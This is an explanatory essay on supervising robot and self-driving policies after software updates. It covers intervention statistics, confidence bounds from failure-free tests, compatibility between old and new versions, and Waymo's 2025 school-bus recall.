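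The cumulative intervention rates include the first round, so they obscure how much the rates changed afterward. If all rounds lasted equally long, the operator who began at 34.6% averaged about 13% over the last two rounds, while the others averaged about 10% and 14%. The operator who averaged about 14% had begun at 16.4%, so that rate barely improved. The study reports how often people intervened but not how well each person's final policy performed alone, so growing trust could account for part of the decline.

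Lin and colleagues used interventions to speed up RL on a real robot arm, with most of the help coming from two automatic controllers. One steers the arm back towards a recorded demonstration. The other follows a programmed plan, with steps such as opening the gripper and trying again. A scheduler trained by RL decides whether the policy or one of the controllers acts next, and incurs a penalty each time it calls a controller. A person can override all of them.

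If the scheduler always called a reliable helper, it could not detect improvements in the policy, just as an operator who always takes over never sees what the robot can do. The system therefore periodically leaves the policy in control for a set number of steps. The policy passes this trial if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. The system lengthens the next trial after several passes in a row and shortens it if the policy strays too far.

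On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 35.78% to 90.51% as its success rate, measured in separate evaluations, rose from zero to 88.33%. Across five tasks, the researchers' method succeeded in 269 of 300 final tests, compared with 251 for each of the two best alternatives.

People controlled 0.77% of the training steps on average, compared with 54.03% for HIL-SERL, an earlier method that relies on human corrections. But people and automatic helpers together controlled 56.04%. An operator who judged the policy only by human takeovers would have seen very few, even when the policy still failed every attempt on its own. The helpers also took considerable engineering. Without the programmed plan, the success rate was zero on both tasks the researchers checked, so the method suits tasks where someone can already program much of the solution.

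### Checking a new policy

Suppose a retrained policy completes *n* independent test runs without failing. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Ai and colleagues' policy for making microwave popcorn succeeded in all 25 of its tests, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 12%. Their mug-hanging policy succeeded in 23 of 25, so its failure rate could be as high as about 23%. Both policies were clearly better than the ones they replaced, but neither result would justify leaving a robot unsupervised where a failure could hurt someone.

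Testers would need 150 wet trips without a drop to show that the warehouse robot now drops fewer than 2% of its loads on wet floors. An ordinary sample of 150 trips would include only seven or eight wet ones, and even if the robot dropped nothing on those, its failure rate on wet floors could still exceed 30%. Crossing the same puddle 150 times wouldn't be enough either, because those trips would not represent other puddles.

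A good robot can also fail such a strict test. If its true failure rate is 1%, it has a 78% chance of dropping at least one load in 150 trips. A longer test that allows a few drops would be better.

Developers also need to test the conditions that the old policy handled well. The same network controls the robot on wet and dry floors, so training that improves its performance on one can worsen it on the other. The most informative method is to run the old and new policies in the same situations and record where each succeeds, because average performance can improve even as the new policy starts failing in situations nobody has been watching.

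### When a better policy makes supervision worse

Suppose the old policy handles 90 of 100 equally common situations and the new one handles 95, with these results:

| | New policy succeeds | New policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy succeeded | 86 | 4 |
| Old policy failed | 9 | 1 |

An operator who has learned the old policy's ten weak spots watches them and catches every failure. After the update, the same operator catches the one old failure that remains and misses the four new ones. The agent's failures have fallen from ten to five, but uncaught failures have risen from zero to four. The operator also spends most of their attention on nine situations that no longer need it.

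Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, measure this problem with a compatibility score, which is the share of the old version's successes that the new version keeps:

$$\text{compatibility} = \frac{\text{situations both versions handle}}{\text{situations the old version handled}} = \frac{86}{90} \approx 96\%$$

In one set of experiments, people learned from experience when to accept an AI adviser's recommendations and when to overrule them. An update could make the adviser more accurate and still make the person and the adviser perform worse together. When the researchers retrained classifiers for three high-stakes decisions, ordinary training did not produce updates compatible with the earlier versions. The adviser only made recommendations, so the experiments did not test people supervising a moving machine.

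Their solution is to add a penalty for new errors during training:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{ordinary loss} + \lambda \times \text{loss on examples the old version got right}$$

A larger λ makes the new version succeed on more of the cases the old version got right, but may reduce overall accuracy. This is worthwhile only if operators know the old version's weak spots and will keep relying on that knowledge. New operators have nothing to unlearn, and operators who get reliable live warnings depend less on memory.

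The score also gives every situation equal weight. If one of the four new failures involves a dropped towel and another an injured person, both reduce compatibility by the same amount. Developers should therefore look at each new failure when the score is low.

When there are few changes, telling operators about them is the easier solution. In the example, a note listing the four new weak spots would let the operator catch every failure again, and listing the nine old ones that are now safe would save effort. A note that said only "improved performance" would be useless, and could be harmful if it led the operator to watch less. Because developers can list only the changes they have found, operators also need a period of closer supervision after each update, even when the new policy performs better on average.

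### Waymo's school bus recall

In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because a software update had broken their handling of stopped school buses, which had apparently worked before. The cars could stop for a bus and then drive on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, the software had long included features to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles, but these caused the fault only after a release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. Waymo does not specify in the report whether either the faulty release or the fix involved retraining a network.

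Waymo first detected the behavior on September 22, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the company installed a fix in all the cars between November 5 and 17. The recall came afterward and formally recorded that repair. By then, Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Further violations soon cast doubt on the repair. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, five of them after Waymo's November 5 letter reassuring the district about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those five may have involved cars that didn't yet have the fix, but that can't explain the later violations, which brought the total to 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News'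 *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The later violations included the case in which the car waited until a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. A software repair that only made the car wait would not have prevented that violation.

Most of the known incidents came after the fix, which prompted NHTSA to open an inquiry in November 2026. This is worrying, but it does not prove that the fix had no effect. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the eight weeks before a fix and 25 in the 25 weeks after it. Most would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate fell from 2.5 to 1. To judge the fix, investigators need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period and how many they passed.

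Like intervention logs, the incident counts are flawed because they depend on who is watching. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's buses have cameras to catch drivers who pass them, while reports from Atlanta depend on someone seeing the car. The six violations recorded in Atlanta therefore don't show that the cars behave better there than in Austin.

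Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but a car can pass a stopped bus without being cited, and the period includes the summer holidays. If the cars had met 3,000 stopped buses and passed none, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate would be about one in 1,000, but if they had met only 30, it would be about one in ten.

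Waymo could also have restricted its service while it found out whether the fix worked. The Austin district asked it to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that the cars would obey the law, but Waymo refused (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). Koopman suggests that Waymo could instead have put safety drivers in the cars or used online tracking to avoid the buses.

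The case for a temporary restriction was strong because the dangerous hours were known in advance, a failure could kill a child, and the evidence that the fix worked was weak. The argument against it was that some passengers would have traveled with human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars committed such violations perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. He says Waymo maintains that its cars were better than human drivers from the start. If Koopman is right, sending passengers to human drivers would have reduced the danger at bus stops. Waymo could help settle the disagreement by publishing, for each software release, how many stopped school buses its cars encountered and how many they passed.
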